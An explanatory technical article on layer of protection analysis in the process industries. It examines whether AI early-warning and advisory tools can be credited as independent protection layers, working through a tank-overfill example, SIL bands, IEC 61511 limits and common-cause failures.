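# Crediting AI monitoring and advisory systems as independent safeguards in quantitative risk analysis

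## What a risk budget is and how a safeguard earns credit in it

A plant that handles flammable or toxic material has several safeguards against each serious accident: a control system, alarms, automatic shutdowns, relief valves, and people in a control room. All of them fail sometimes. In a quantitative risk analysis, engineers estimate how many times per year an accident will get past every safeguard. They compare that estimate with the risk budget, which is the highest frequency they will tolerate for harm of that severity. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the plant needs more protection. Plants have begun to add AI tools as safeguards, mostly software that looks for early signs of trouble in plant data and warns or advises the operators. Rules that engineers wrote for valves, alarms and automatic shutdowns determine whether an analyst may count such a tool.

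The process industries mostly do this calculation with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Chemical companies developed the method separately during the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published a common version in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). According to the book, companies had sometimes decided how much protection a process needed by subjective argument, or by who was loudest. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says that analysts have probably carried out several million LOPA studies, and criticizes many of them for breaking the method's rules. William Bridges and Art Dowell were also primary authors of the 2001 book, so their criticism carries some weight.

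### The calculation

LOPA takes one scenario at a time, a single cause leading to a single consequence. The cause is the initiating event: the failure or error that starts the accident sequence. Safeguards that meet the criteria for counting are independent protection layers (IPLs). A demand is an occasion on which a layer has to act, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is, in the definition of AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, the probability that it will fail to perform its function when challenged. The accident happens only if the initiating event occurs and every layer then fails, so the analyst multiplies:

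accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The first term on the right is a frequency, and the others are probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two layers with a PFD of 0.1 each seem to have a combined PFD of 0.01, but if one shared sensor causes most of their failures, the true figure is closer to 0.1.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, gives a fuller version of the formula. The group was responding to the 2005 explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot, which followed the overfilling of a petrol tank. Its version adds two kinds of probability. The first covers enabling conditions, which must hold for the initiating event to matter. For example, a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it. The second covers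 conditional modifiers, which concern what happens after the release, such as whether the vapour ignites or anyone is nearby. Bridges and Dowell would prefer analysts to leave both out, having often seen them added to bring a bad result under the limit.

The British formula also adds up the results for every initiating event that leads to the same harm. A gauge can stick, an operator can send fuel to the wrong tank, or someone can miscalculate the space left, and each of these starts its own sequence. Analysts handle this differently, and Chambers describes the choice between single and multiple initiating events as a common issue in LOPA. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, funded by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined how operators of fuel sites had done their analyses. According to the *Safety and environmental standards*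 report, the review found incomplete lists of initiating events, so the operators may have underestimated how often their protection layers would have to act.

Company policy partly sets the limit against which a scenario's estimated frequency is compared. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from an engineering consultancy, gives a typical scale of limits: 0.01 a year for a first-aid injury, 0.0001 for a severe injury, 0.00001 for one death and 0.000001 for several deaths. The British report uses bands. A scenario that could kill between one and fifty people, at a frequency between 0.0001 and 0.00001 a year, is tolerable only if the operator has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

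### PFD, credit and the four SIL bands

Credit is the risk reduction that an analyst claims for a layer, and it equals 1 divided by the layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD). A layer that fails on one demand in ten has a PFD of 0.1 and a credit of 10. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) mostly uses powers of ten. Kenexis gives a credit of 10 for an operator's response to an alarm and 100 for a spring-loaded relief valve in clean service.

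Automatic shutdowns have a more formal scale. A safety instrumented function (SIF) consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final device, usually a valve, which together bring the plant to a safe state. The international standard IEC 61508, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, sort these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out the bands for functions that act only on demand:

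| SIL | Average PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

LOPA analysts commonly use the cautious end of the band. Kenexis gives a SIL 1 function a risk reduction factor of 10, a SIL 2 function 100 and a SIL 3 function 1,000.

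For hardware, the PFD is calculated from a failure rate and a test interval. A seized shutoff valve goes unnoticed until a demand arrives or someone tests it. If such hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the plant tests the valve every T years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, and the PFD is roughly λT/2. The valve assembly in the 61508 Association's worked example has 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. With a yearly test, its PFD is about 0.009, which earns a credit of a little over 100.

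The complete function in that example has three pressure transmitters, two of which must agree, and duplicated logic and valves. Its calculated credit is 777. For the same equipment, the credit falls to 295 when the calculation allows for proof tests that miss some faults and for a larger share of failures with a common cause. Both values are within SIL 2.

Credit also applies to the whole layer, including the people and fittings around the main device. Bridges and his co-authors illustrate this with relief valves. Several companies found that the relief valve failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. The isolation valves beside it, which must stay open for it to work, were wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even when tagged as sealed open. The CCPS committee compiling standard values therefore set the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the whole arrangement at 0.1, until a site proves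 a lower error rate or installs something more dependable than a tag. An analyst who looked only at the relief valve could have claimed ten times as much credit, or more.

### What a safeguard must be before it counts

AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario without being adversely affected by the initiating event or any other layer. An IPL must have seven core attributes. The explanations below draw on *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from the process safety consultancy Primatech.

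- Independence: neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer can disable it.
- Functionality: it can stop the sequence in the time available, in every operating mode in which the accident could happen.
- Integrity: its design and management justify the PFD that the analyst claims.
- Reliability: it works to its specification for a stated period under the conditions it will actually meet.
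- Auditability: inspections, tests and records allow someone to check that it still performs as claimed.
- Access security: physical and administrative controls make it hard for anyone to alter it by accident or without permission.
- Management of change: people review, document and approve a modification before they make it.

The British report has a shorter list (effective, independent, auditable) but defines "effective" more explicitly. A layer needs a way to detect the hazard, decide what to do, and act in time. A high-level alarm alone provides only detection. It becomes a layer when combined with a person who knows the right response and a valve or pump that will stop the flow.

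Many useful safety measures fail these criteria. Kenexis tells trainees not to count training or preventive maintenance, because neither acts once the sequence has begun. A bund, a wall built around a tank to contain spills, may keep petrol out of the groundwater but cannot prevent a vapour cloud, so it can count against pollution but not against an explosion. A second alarm earns no extra credit if it goes to an operator whose response the analyst has already counted. Bridges and Dowell extend this rule to the whole work group, which can be counted only once per scenario. They also give no credit to a layer that the site does not maintain well enough to achieve its claimed PFD.

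The British report discusses tank monitoring systems that resemble the AI tools now on offer. By 2009 some of them could already warn of a stuck gauge or of liquid moving when no transfer was due. The report treats these functions as useful aids but does not count them as a protection layer, because the sites did not design or manage them to the safety standard and the warnings typically went to the same operator who had to stop the transfer. An analyst may use them to support the reliability claimed for that operator, as part of the tank's ordinary control. Even then the report advises care, because an operator may come to rely on the aid to know when to act.

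A safeguard may be worth keeping even if it gets no credit. The analyst leaves it out of the calculation because including it would count the same protection twice or add a number that nobody can check.

### The tank example

The later sections also use this invented example. A storage tank has a level control loop, which is part of the process control system that runs the plant in normal operation. When the loop fails, the tank keeps filling. Two layers of protection are meant to prevent an overflow.

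| Step | Value | Resulting frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Level control loop fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator fails to respond to a separate high-level alarm | PFD 0.1 | 0.01 a year |
| Automatic high-level trip fails | PFD 0.1 | 0.001 a year |
| Tolerable frequency | | 0.0001 a year |

The calculated frequency is one overflow in a thousand years, which is ten times the limit of one in ten thousand years.

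These are ordinary values. Under the British guidance, an analyst may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 an hour, or about 0.09 a year, for a control system outside IEC 61511. The guidance also caps the credit at 10 each for an alarm that runs through the process control system and a trip that does not comply with the standard. The limit of 0.0001 a year matches the severe-injury line on the Kenexis scale, but it would be lenient for a petrol tank whose overflow could explode and kill people.

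A vendor now offers the site an AI tool that reads the plant's stored operating data, looks for patterns that precede an overflow, and displays a warning on a control room screen. The vendor claims it detects 95% of such events. On the simplest reading, the tool misses 5%, so its PFD is 0.05 and its credit is 20. The accident frequency then drops from 0.001 to 0.00005 a year, half the limit, and the site avoids the expense of new hardware.

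The multiplication is correct, but the tool can fill the gap only if it is a complete and independent layer with a known PFD. Its stored data may come from the level instrument whose failure started the sequence. Its warning goes to the control room, where someone has already failed to respond to an alarm in this scenario. The 95% figure comes from events in a vendor's trial and may not hold for real demands at this tank.

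### How precise the answer is

A result such as 0.00005 a year looks more exact than it is. Bridges and his co-authors say each input is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. For a component whose PFD ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 in the data, with a mean of 0.008, they would write 10⁻² and add that the exponent may be off by one, because 0.008 would suggest more precision than the data support. The product of several such numbers can be no more certain than the least certain of them.

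Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that errors in the different factors cancel. At a real site the errors tend to be in the same direction, because one department maintains all the layers and one management system governs all the people. If the control loop fails more often than the handbook figure, the trip and the alarm probably do too.

They conclude from this that a calculated risk below 0.0001 a year is "meaningless and not supportable", because at that level they expect mistakes by the people who operate and maintain all the layers to outweigh everything in the formula. Their evidence comes from nuclear power. Licensing studies put the frequency of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, but the paper counts eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one in a thousand. The comparison is crude because it pools reactors from many countries, and readers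 cannot check three of the eight meltdowns, which are unpublished. The five published ones alone would still make the observed rate more than 500 times the predicted one. How far this applies to chemical plants is a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove how fast the uncertainty grows as the calculated risk falls.

Common practice is hard to reconcile with Bridges and Dowell's threshold, since Kenexis and the British report both use limits well below 0.0001 a year for fatal accidents. Bridges and Dowell partly defend the practice. They explain that most organisations set their limits by running LOPA or a similar method on scenarios that experts already considered well protected. The limit and the result then come from the same kind of calculation, so comparing them can be informative even if neither is a true frequency. The paper advises relying on comparisons between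 ways of reducing risk rather than on the numbers themselves.

That defence is weaker for the AI tool. The scenarios behind existing limits included relief valves, trips and alarms whose values industry had used for years, while a vendor's 95% has no such history. The exact percentage also matters little, because the site needs only a factor of ten. That is about the smallest difference LOPA can resolve, so a credit of 20 is not meaningfully different from a credit of 10. In the tank example, the claimed result of 0.00005 a year is also below the level at which Bridges and Dowell stop believing the arithmetic. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 97% would lower that figure without making it more believable.

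## Define what the AI tool does in the accident sequence

In the tank example, the analyst used the vendor's 95% detection rate as if the tool were a complete protection layer, but the tool may do less than that, or something different. Before using any figure, the analyst should write down what the tool detects, who or what responds, and which valve or pump then stops the flow. The analyst can then identify which term of the calculation, if any, the tool can change.

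Listing a safeguard only as "AI early-warning system" would be as incomplete as listing only an alarm's tag. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) gives the example of "PAHH-702", the tag of a high-pressure alarm. This entry leaves out the operator's response and the manual valve that the operator has to close. Dowell began reading hazard studies in 1978 and still sees such entries frequently.

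### Five roles and the terms they affect

| Role of the tool | Example at the tank | Term it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Detects and shuts down automatically | Closes the inlet valve when it predicts an overflow | PFD of a layer |
| Alerts or advises a person | Warns the operator, who closes the valve | Part of the PFD of a human layer |
| Monitors the condition of equipment | Spots a sticking control valve, which maintenance staff repair | Initiating event frequency |
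| Checks a safety function for faults | Notices that the trip's level sensor has frozen | Rate of undetected failures in that function |
| Helps with hazard studies | Suggests causes of overflow to the study team | None |

Automatic shutdown by AI already exists for machinery. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta announced a SIL 1 certificate for NeuraSafe, a camera that detects people near presses, crushers and robots. The company describes the certificate as the first for a camera of this kind. NeuraSafe can stop a machine within milliseconds or keep it from starting. If a site uses it only to flash and sound a warning, its role is alerting. The certificate applies to the sensor, but the layer's PFD also depends on the equipment that cuts the power and stops the machine.

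Multiplying the initiating event frequency by a layer's PFD no longer works when demands are frequent, such as when people walk into a machine's danger zone every day. Bridges and colleagues class a layer as "high demand" when demands arrive more than twice as often as tests. In their example, a layer with a PFD of 0.01 is tested once a year and faces ten demands a year. Multiplying gives 0.1 accidents a year, but the layer fails only about 0.02 times a year. This rate comes from solving PFD = λT/2 for the failure rate λ, where T is the test interval. The analyst should use that failure rate in place of the initiating event frequency, and not multiply by the layer's PFD again.

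*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) notes that industrial AI typically advises an operator, engineer or manager, who makes the decision, rather than acting on the plant itself. One example is Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, which TotalEnergies is piloting on a coking unit at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the tool forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm, which gave operators time to correct them. Industry EMEA's *AI Assistant Predicts Industrial Alarms Before Occurrence* gives a warning time of 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. A PFD cannot be calculated from five correct forecasts without knowing how many events the tool missed, and even that number would cover only the detection part of the layer.

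Honeywell (2025) also promotes the product for forecasting maintenance events, which is condition monitoring. If technicians repair a sticking valve before the control loop fails, the initiating event happens less often. Bridges and his co-authors accept that inspection and calibration can reduce a loop's failure rate, but point out that this work may only maintain the rate the analyst has already assumed. At the tank there is almost nothing to gain, because the assumed failure rate is already close to the lowest the British guidance allows.

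They also warn that site staff might not count failures that someone corrected before they caused a problem. A loop that stopped working has failed, even if the AI tool detected the failure in time. Only repairs made before the loop stops working lower its failure rate.

Diagnostics work inside a safety function by revealing its hidden failures. The tank's trip can fail unnoticed if its level transmitter freezes or if someone leaves the root valve between the tank and the transmitter closed. Dowell suggests comparing the transmitter with others that cover the same range and raising an alarm when they disagree. An AI model could make a subtler comparison of the same kind. λ in the PFD formula counts only hidden failures, so it excludes a failure that the model reveals, provided someone promptly repairs the fault or shuts the plant down. The valve assembly in the earlier worked example had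 a PFD of about 0.009. A diagnostic that revealed half of its hidden failures would reduce that to about 0.005 and double the credit for the valve. Dowell also includes the probability that the operator fails to respond to the diagnostic alarm.

In a hazard study, a language model can propose causes of accidents that the team has overlooked. Koelemij lists engineering support of this general kind among the current uses of industrial AI. Such a tool has no term in the calculation because it does nothing once an accident sequence, such as a tank overfill, has begun. It can still change the result, because each new initiating event adds to the total frequency, so a good assistant will often raise the calculated risk.

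### The usage levels of TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI in functional safety (the field that covers automatic protection such as trips), uses a similar classification. It grades each application by usage level, and separately by a technology class that depends on how far existing safety standards can cover the AI's development. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The tank examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

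| Level | Place of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Model that closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions | Diagnostic for the trip's level sensor |
| B1 | Only in the development of the system; the resulting function can make automated decisions | Offline tool that produces the trip logic |
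| B2 | Only in the development of the system, without automated decisions | Assistant that checks the trip's specification |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Early warning that reduces demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Energy-use model on an isolated computer |

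Level C covers most advisory tools. A note in TR 5469 places in this level any AI that clearly reduces risk further but "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". In LOPA, an analyst can check this by giving the tool no credit and seeing whether the scenario still meets its limit. If it does, a failure of the tool leaves the plant with the risk that the analyst has already calculated and the company has already accepted. Invanta divides its range similarly, selling a cheaper camera, NeuraSmart, as a "complementary" safety system beside the certified one.

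The tank fails the check because its calculated frequency without the tool is ten times the limit. The site wants to use the tool to meet the limit. The tool's failure would then be critical, so the note would no longer apply, and the site should treat the tool as part of a safety function. If the site met the limit with a better trip instead, the same software could stay at level C. The level therefore depends on whether the risk calculation relies on the tool to meet the limit, as well as on how the tool works.

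A tool at level C can also do harm. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. A false warning might lead an operator to divert petrol into another tank, which then overflows. Koelemij similarly argues that advice can influence how operators interpret alarms and which repairs come first.

This makes level D hard to justify for anything that operators read. TR 5469 is more permissive and would allow level C or D for a simulation that shows a human supervisor the likely outcomes of a decision. But it warns that human oversight can introduce risks, for example when a driver takes over from a cautious self-driving car because he has not noticed black ice. TR 5469 also expects models at levels A1 to C to do all their learning offline, during development, while a level D model may keep learning in service.

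### Where a layer begins and ends

Dowell's rule for a complete layer is "Detect, Decide, Deflect", which is close to the British definition of an effective layer. He draws the layer's boundary from where the sensor touches the process fluid to where the final device touches it. The PFD has to cover every piece of equipment and every human action in between.

Even a bund, which needs no sensor to contain a leak, may depend on other equipment. Dowell describes a tank that overflows because its level control has failed while a pipeline keeps filling it. The bund will overflow too unless something detects the liquid and someone stops the flow. In that scenario, the detection and shutoff are part of the same protection layer as the bund.

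Human error can also disable an automatic trip when no component has failed. A technician may close the root valve for a calibration and forget to reopen it, or leave the trip in bypass. IEC 61511's calculation covers the sensor, logic unit and valve but omits these errors. Dowell includes them, and expects very few existing SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions to deliver more than SIL 1 in practice. He relies on his firm's experience and gives no failure data, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Dowell and Massello (2026) report that most SIL calculations still omit human error.

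Operators can bypass an AI tool by muting its notifications or closing its window, and engineers can do so by taking the model offline for an update. The International Society of Automation's *Creating a LOPA project report* shows how to account for this lost time. In its example, the operators of a distillation column kept the temperature controller in manual about 25% of the time. Even if the controller worked on 90% of demands while in automatic, it would work on only 0.9 × 0.75 of all demands, which gives a PFD of about 0.33. A layer must be at least 90% dependable, so the controller could not count as one.

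Another of Dowell's examples resembles the AI tool. A site had no operators on duty at weekends, so it wired a tank's high-level alarm to the boiler house, which always had staff. The boiler operator would radio a unit operator or the emergency team, who would close three valves. Dowell includes five items in the PFD: the alarm hardware, the boiler operator, the radio link, the person at the tank and the valves.

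### The chain for the tank tool

The warning from the AI tool also passes through five links. These probabilities are illustrative.

| Link | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Level sensor gives a wrong reading | 0.01 |
| AI model misses the event | 0.05 |
| Data path to the model or the screen fails | 0.01 |
| Operator does not respond correctly in time | 0.1 |
| Inlet valve does not close | 0.01 |

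The layer works only if every link works, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.83. The PFD is therefore about 0.17 and the credit just under 6. Dowell instead adds the links' failure probabilities, which gives 0.18. This is slightly too high because it double-counts occasions when two links fail together, but the difference does not matter here.

With the full chain, the calculated frequency is 0.00017 overflows a year instead of 0.00005, so it still exceeds the tank's limit. The layer works on only 83% of demands, below ISA's 90% threshold, so an analyst cannot round its failure probability of 0.17 to 0.1 and claim a credit of 10, even though LOPA works in powers of ten.

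Even if the AI never missed an event, the other four links would still give a PFD of about 0.13 and a credit of only about 8. The operator contributes most to this PFD, and operator reliability depends on the time available, the instructions and the other work in the control room. If the tool closed the valve itself, the PFD would fall to about 0.08 and the credit would rise to about 13. But the tool would then be at usage level A1, and the British guidance would limit the credit to 10 unless the whole function complied with IEC 61511.

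The chain may count the sensor and valve twice, because the customary 0.1 for an operator's response often covers the whole arrangement. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) applies the 0.1 to a complete human layer that meets the paper's conditions. If the 0.1 already includes the sensor and valve, the analyst adds only the AI's missed detections to it. The PFD is then about 0.145 and the credit about 7, which is still too low. Both results are also optimistic, because they assume that the new layer shares nothing with the control loop, the existing alarm or the trip.

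### Counting one tool twice

A product that forecasts both equipment faults and process upsets can easily end up in two terms of the calculation. Suppose the site claims that the tool's maintenance warnings prevent nine out of ten control loop failures, and that its overflow warnings form a layer with a PFD of 0.1. Both claims are generous, given the limits above. The first claim lowers the initiating event frequency from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, and the second adds another factor of 0.1. With the existing alarm and trip, the calculation becomes 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00001 overflows a year, which is 100 times lower than it would be without the tool.

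The loop failures that remain are the ones the tool did not prevent, perhaps because a sensor was drifting or because the fault was unlike anything in the model's training data. The second claim assumes that the same model, using the same data, will catch nine out of ten of these failures as the level rises. If the cause of the first miss also stops the model from detecting the overflow, the layer adds no protection and the true frequency is 0.0001 a year, ten times the calculated figure.

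LOPA has long allowed credit for the process control system only if it is "not associated with the initiating event being considered". This condition appears in a table from the 2001 LOPA book, which AIChE's *Errata LOPA Table 6.4 page 96* reproduces.

The paper on human response by Bridges and colleagues describes an example from a set of storage spheres. The initiating event was an operator's failure to switch away from a sphere with a low level, a decision that relied on the level indication. The study team gave no credit to the low-level indication and alarm because they were part of the cause, even though the site inspected them every year. Another alarm took its signal from the safety system's own transmitters and left more than an hour to respond. The team was willing to credit this alarm once the site had written a response guide and each operator practised the response yearly.

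Analysts also double count by splitting one system in two. Bridges and colleagues have seen organisations enter a single trip, with two sensors, one logic unit and two valves, as two separate trips. The calculated PFD falls only because the calculation ignores the shared logic unit and the causes that could disable both sensors or both valves. Counting two kinds of alert from one AI model as separate safeguards would be the same error.

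The site should claim credit for the tool in only one term, the one for which the site has better evidence. That term is the initiating event frequency if the site has years of maintenance records showing fewer loop failures, or the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if it has tested the whole response from sensor to valve. The study can mention the other benefit in a comment, without a number.

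## Test whether the tool is independent

If the site claims the tank tool only as a protection layer, the analyst must show that the tool would still work after the control loop has failed and while the other layers are failing too. This means checking that the tool is independent of the initiating event, every other credited layer, the process control system, and the people whose response the analysis already credits. The initiating event comes first because if it disables the tool, the tool fails in every accident with that cause, however well the site has separated it from everything else.

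Bridges and colleagues call independence the most important rule in LOPA. In their experience, analysts break it only occasionally and seldom on purpose. With an AI tool, it is easier to break the rule by accident, because many of the tool's connections to the plant are in software and do not appear on piping drawings.

### Trace what the tool shares

The analyst should get a complete list of the model's inputs from the vendor. Plants identify each signal by a tag, and an engineer can trace each tag back through the historian (the database of stored operating data) to a physical instrument. A tag that looks like a separate measurement may be calculated from another one. For example, the control system may calculate "tank volume" from the level transmitter. The engineer then traces the model's output to the screen, the person who reads it and the valve that stops the flow.

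| What the tool may share | Where to look | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitters | Piping and instrumentation diagram, loop diagrams | Does any input come from an instrument in the control loop, alarm or trip? |
| Stored data | Tag list, data-flow diagram | Does the historian calculate, smooth or fill in any values? |
| Network and servers | Network drawing, server list | Which switches, firewalls and host machines do the tool and the alarms both need? |
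| Power | Electrical single-line diagram | Do they have a common breaker or backup supply? |
| Valves and pumps | Piping and instrumentation diagram, trip logic chart | Does the response use a valve that has already failed in this scenario? |
| Operators | Alarm procedures, shift roster | Who receives the warning, and has the analyst already counted them? |

Drawings do not show every shared cause. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a contributor since 1994 to ISA 84, a committee that works on the standard, gives an example in the Kenexis podcast. Two flow transmitters with separate connections to a pipe can still plug at the same time, because the same fluid runs past both. He adds that one switch may bypass several devices. At many companies, a smaller group of instrumentation specialists checks for such links after the LOPA. For an AI tool, that group also needs someone who knows how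 the data reach the model.

An input list shows what the tool receives but not which inputs it relies on. To find out, the vendor can replay a recorded or simulated overflow with the level tag frozen at its last good value. If the warning disappears, the tool depends on that transmitter, even if it also reads the flow meters. The vendor should repeat the replay for every input that the tool shares with the control loop, the alarm or the trip.

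### Independence from the initiating event

Marszal points out that if a failed transmitter starts the accident, an analyst cannot expect it to work again for the protection layer. Primatech likewise gives no credit to a layer that needs a utility when the loss of that utility is the initiating event.

The tank's control loop can fail in several ways, and the tool may share only one of them. For illustration, suppose the level transmitter causes 40% of the loop's failures and the controller or the valve causes the rest. Suppose also that the tool needs the same transmitter but otherwise has a PFD of 0.1. The analyst can then divide the initiating event into transmitter failures and controller or valve failures.

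| Cause of loop failure | Frequency a year | Credit for the tool | Overflows a year, with alarm and trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter sticks | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Controller or valve fails | 0.06 | 10 | 0.00006 |
| Both causes | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.00046 |

The tool has a credit of 10 for most failures of the loop, but its overall credit is 2.2. Improving the model would hardly change the overall credit, because the stuck transmitter alone produces four times the tolerable frequency.

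Splitting the control loop's failure into separate causes must not lower its total estimated rate. The rates for those causes should still add up to at least 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, the minimum that clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511-1 sets for control systems and that the British guidance also uses.

### Independence from the other layers

The vendor might propose that the tool read the trip's level transmitter instead of the control loop's. That removes the dependence on the initiating event but creates a dependence on the trip, because a frozen trip transmitter would disable both the trip and the tool. A third transmitter would solve both problems, as long as it does not fail for the same reason as the others.

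The tool also needs a valve or pump that no other part of the scenario relies on. If the operator responds to the warning by closing the control valve, the response fails whenever a jam in that valve started the sequence. Closing the trip's valve fails whenever that valve is why the trip did not work.

One layer can also cause another to fail. For example, an AI tool could flood the network with data requests until the alarm display stops working. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the standard's definition of common-cause failures as concurrent failures of different devices that result from a single event and are not consequences of each other. The alarm failure falls outside that definition because the tool's fault causes it, but clause 9.4 of the standard requires an assessment of such dependent failures as well as common-cause ones.

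When two safeguards depend on each other, Primatech credits only one. It suggests choosing the one with the higher PFD, to be cautious, or the one that receives the first demand. At the tank, either method would credit the AI warning, which comes before the alarm and had a PFD of about 0.17 in the earlier chain. The calculated frequency would then be 0.0017 overflows a year, up from 0.001 without the tool. The site can avoid this increase by treating the tool as an uncredited aid and keeping the credit for the alarm, as long as the tool cannot interfere with the alarm or the response to it.

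### The limits on layers in the process control system

Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511-1 limits how much protection an analyst may claim from the process control system. This clause is from edition 2.1, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), which combines the 2016 standard with a 2017 amendment. IEC (2026), a set of standards dated 13 February 2026, still contains that edition. Older documents may cite clause 9.4 for the same subject, because the first edition had an extra clause on SIL 4 before it.

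| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| 9.3.2 | A layer in the process control system may have a credit of at most 10. |
| 9.3.3 | A higher claim requires the site to design and manage the control system to IEC 61511. |
| 9.3.4 | Without such compliance, an analyst may claim one layer if the control system started the sequence, or two if it did not. |
| 9.3.5 | Each layer must be separate enough from the initiating event and from the other layer to support its claimed credit. |

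Marszal explains the numerical limit with a fired heater, in which fuel heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system runs the flow loop, raises an alarm when the tubes get too hot, and can turn the burner down to a minimum flame. If the flow loop fails, the analyst may credit either the alarm or the minimum flame, but not both. The minimum flame would probably fail the test anyway, because it uses the loop's flow sensor. If a pump outside the control system fails instead, the analyst may credit both.

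The tank's initiating event is a control loop failure, so clause 9.3.4 allows one layer in the control system. If the existing high-level alarm reaches the operators through that system, the alarm counts as that layer and the tool gets no credit. The tool could qualify if the alarm had its own wiring and display, but the tool's credit could not exceed 10.

Running the tool on its own server does not necessarily make it a layer outside the control system, though a vendor may argue that it does. The standard's definition of a process control system covers all the devices needed to run the process as intended, and a note to the definition includes monitoring and alarms among the typical functions. If the tool gets its data from the control system and displays its warnings there, it is safer to count it as one of the permitted layers.

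Experts disagree about how much two control-system layers may share. Bridges and his co-authors accept only a common backplane, the board that connects the cards in a controller. They want separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and final devices. Marszal would also allow a common processor. His fault trees show that two layers that share nothing else can reach a combined credit of 100 but not 1,000. This would fit a processor that fails on between one in a hundred and one in a thousand demands, since the layers together cannot be more reliable than the part they share.

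An example in IEC 61511-2, the guidance part of the standard, follows the stricter arrangement by giving the protection layer its own logic unit when a control loop is the initiating event. Clause 9.3.5 prescribes neither arrangement. A site that relies on a common processor should have a calculation to support that choice.

Adding a spare computer does not make the tool independent. According to a note in the standard, a hot backup controller, which takes over when the main one fails, is not independent of it. The two have the same firmware and diagnostics, and the backup takes over only if something detects the failure. A second server running a copy of the AI model has the same weakness. It helps if the first server crashes, but the copy will miss any overflow that the original model misses.

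### Independence from the people already counted

Bridges and his co-authors count a work group only once per scenario. The group can be an operations shift, or a team of operators and maintenance staff working on running equipment. Assigning the second response to another member of the same shift therefore usually fails the independence test. They blame part of the confusion about this on the 2001 LOPA book, which was unclear, and say that a 2015 CCPS book is clearer.

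Members of a crew tend to fail together because they share a workload, a supervisor and an understanding of what the plant is doing. If they believe the level gauge is faulty, they may dismiss both the AI warning and the alarm.

The tank tool alerts the same crew whose response to the high-level alarm already has a credit of 10. It therefore adds no further credit, and the frequency stays at 0.001 overflows a year, regardless of the model's accuracy or the source of its data. An earlier warning may make the crew's single response more reliable, but that would lower the PFD of the existing human layer rather than add a second layer.

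The site could send the warning to a different group, such as a remote monitoring centre, but that group would have to be able to stop the flow itself. If the centre can only telephone the control room, the response still relies on the original crew. When an operator's mistake starts the sequence, Primatech also rules out any layer that needs the same operator to act.

Maintenance staff can also link layers that look separate on every drawing. A technician who miscalibrates one level transmitter may make the same mistake on the next. For an AI tool, the analyst should check whether the same person maintains the tag list, the alarm limits and the model.

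### Calculate the effect of shared causes

Two layers may share only some of their causes of failure. Suppose each has a PFD of p, and a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable both. A shared cause then occurs with probability βp. Otherwise, each layer has to fail separately, with probability (1 − β)p, and the chance that both do so is the square of that. Adding the two possibilities gives:

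joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

One layer alone would fail with probability p, so dividing p by the joint failure probability gives the credit the second layer actually adds. In the table, p = 0.1 for both the alarm and the AI tool, and the tank's trip is assumed to be independent of them.

| β | Joint failure | Credit for the second layer | Overflows a year at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.0001 |
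| 0.05 | 0.014 | 7.1 | 0.00014 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 5.5 | 0.00018 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 3.8 | 0.00026 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 1.9 | 0.00053 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.001 |

The tank only just meets its limit of 0.0001 when the layers have no causes of failure in common. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the second layer loses almost half its credit.

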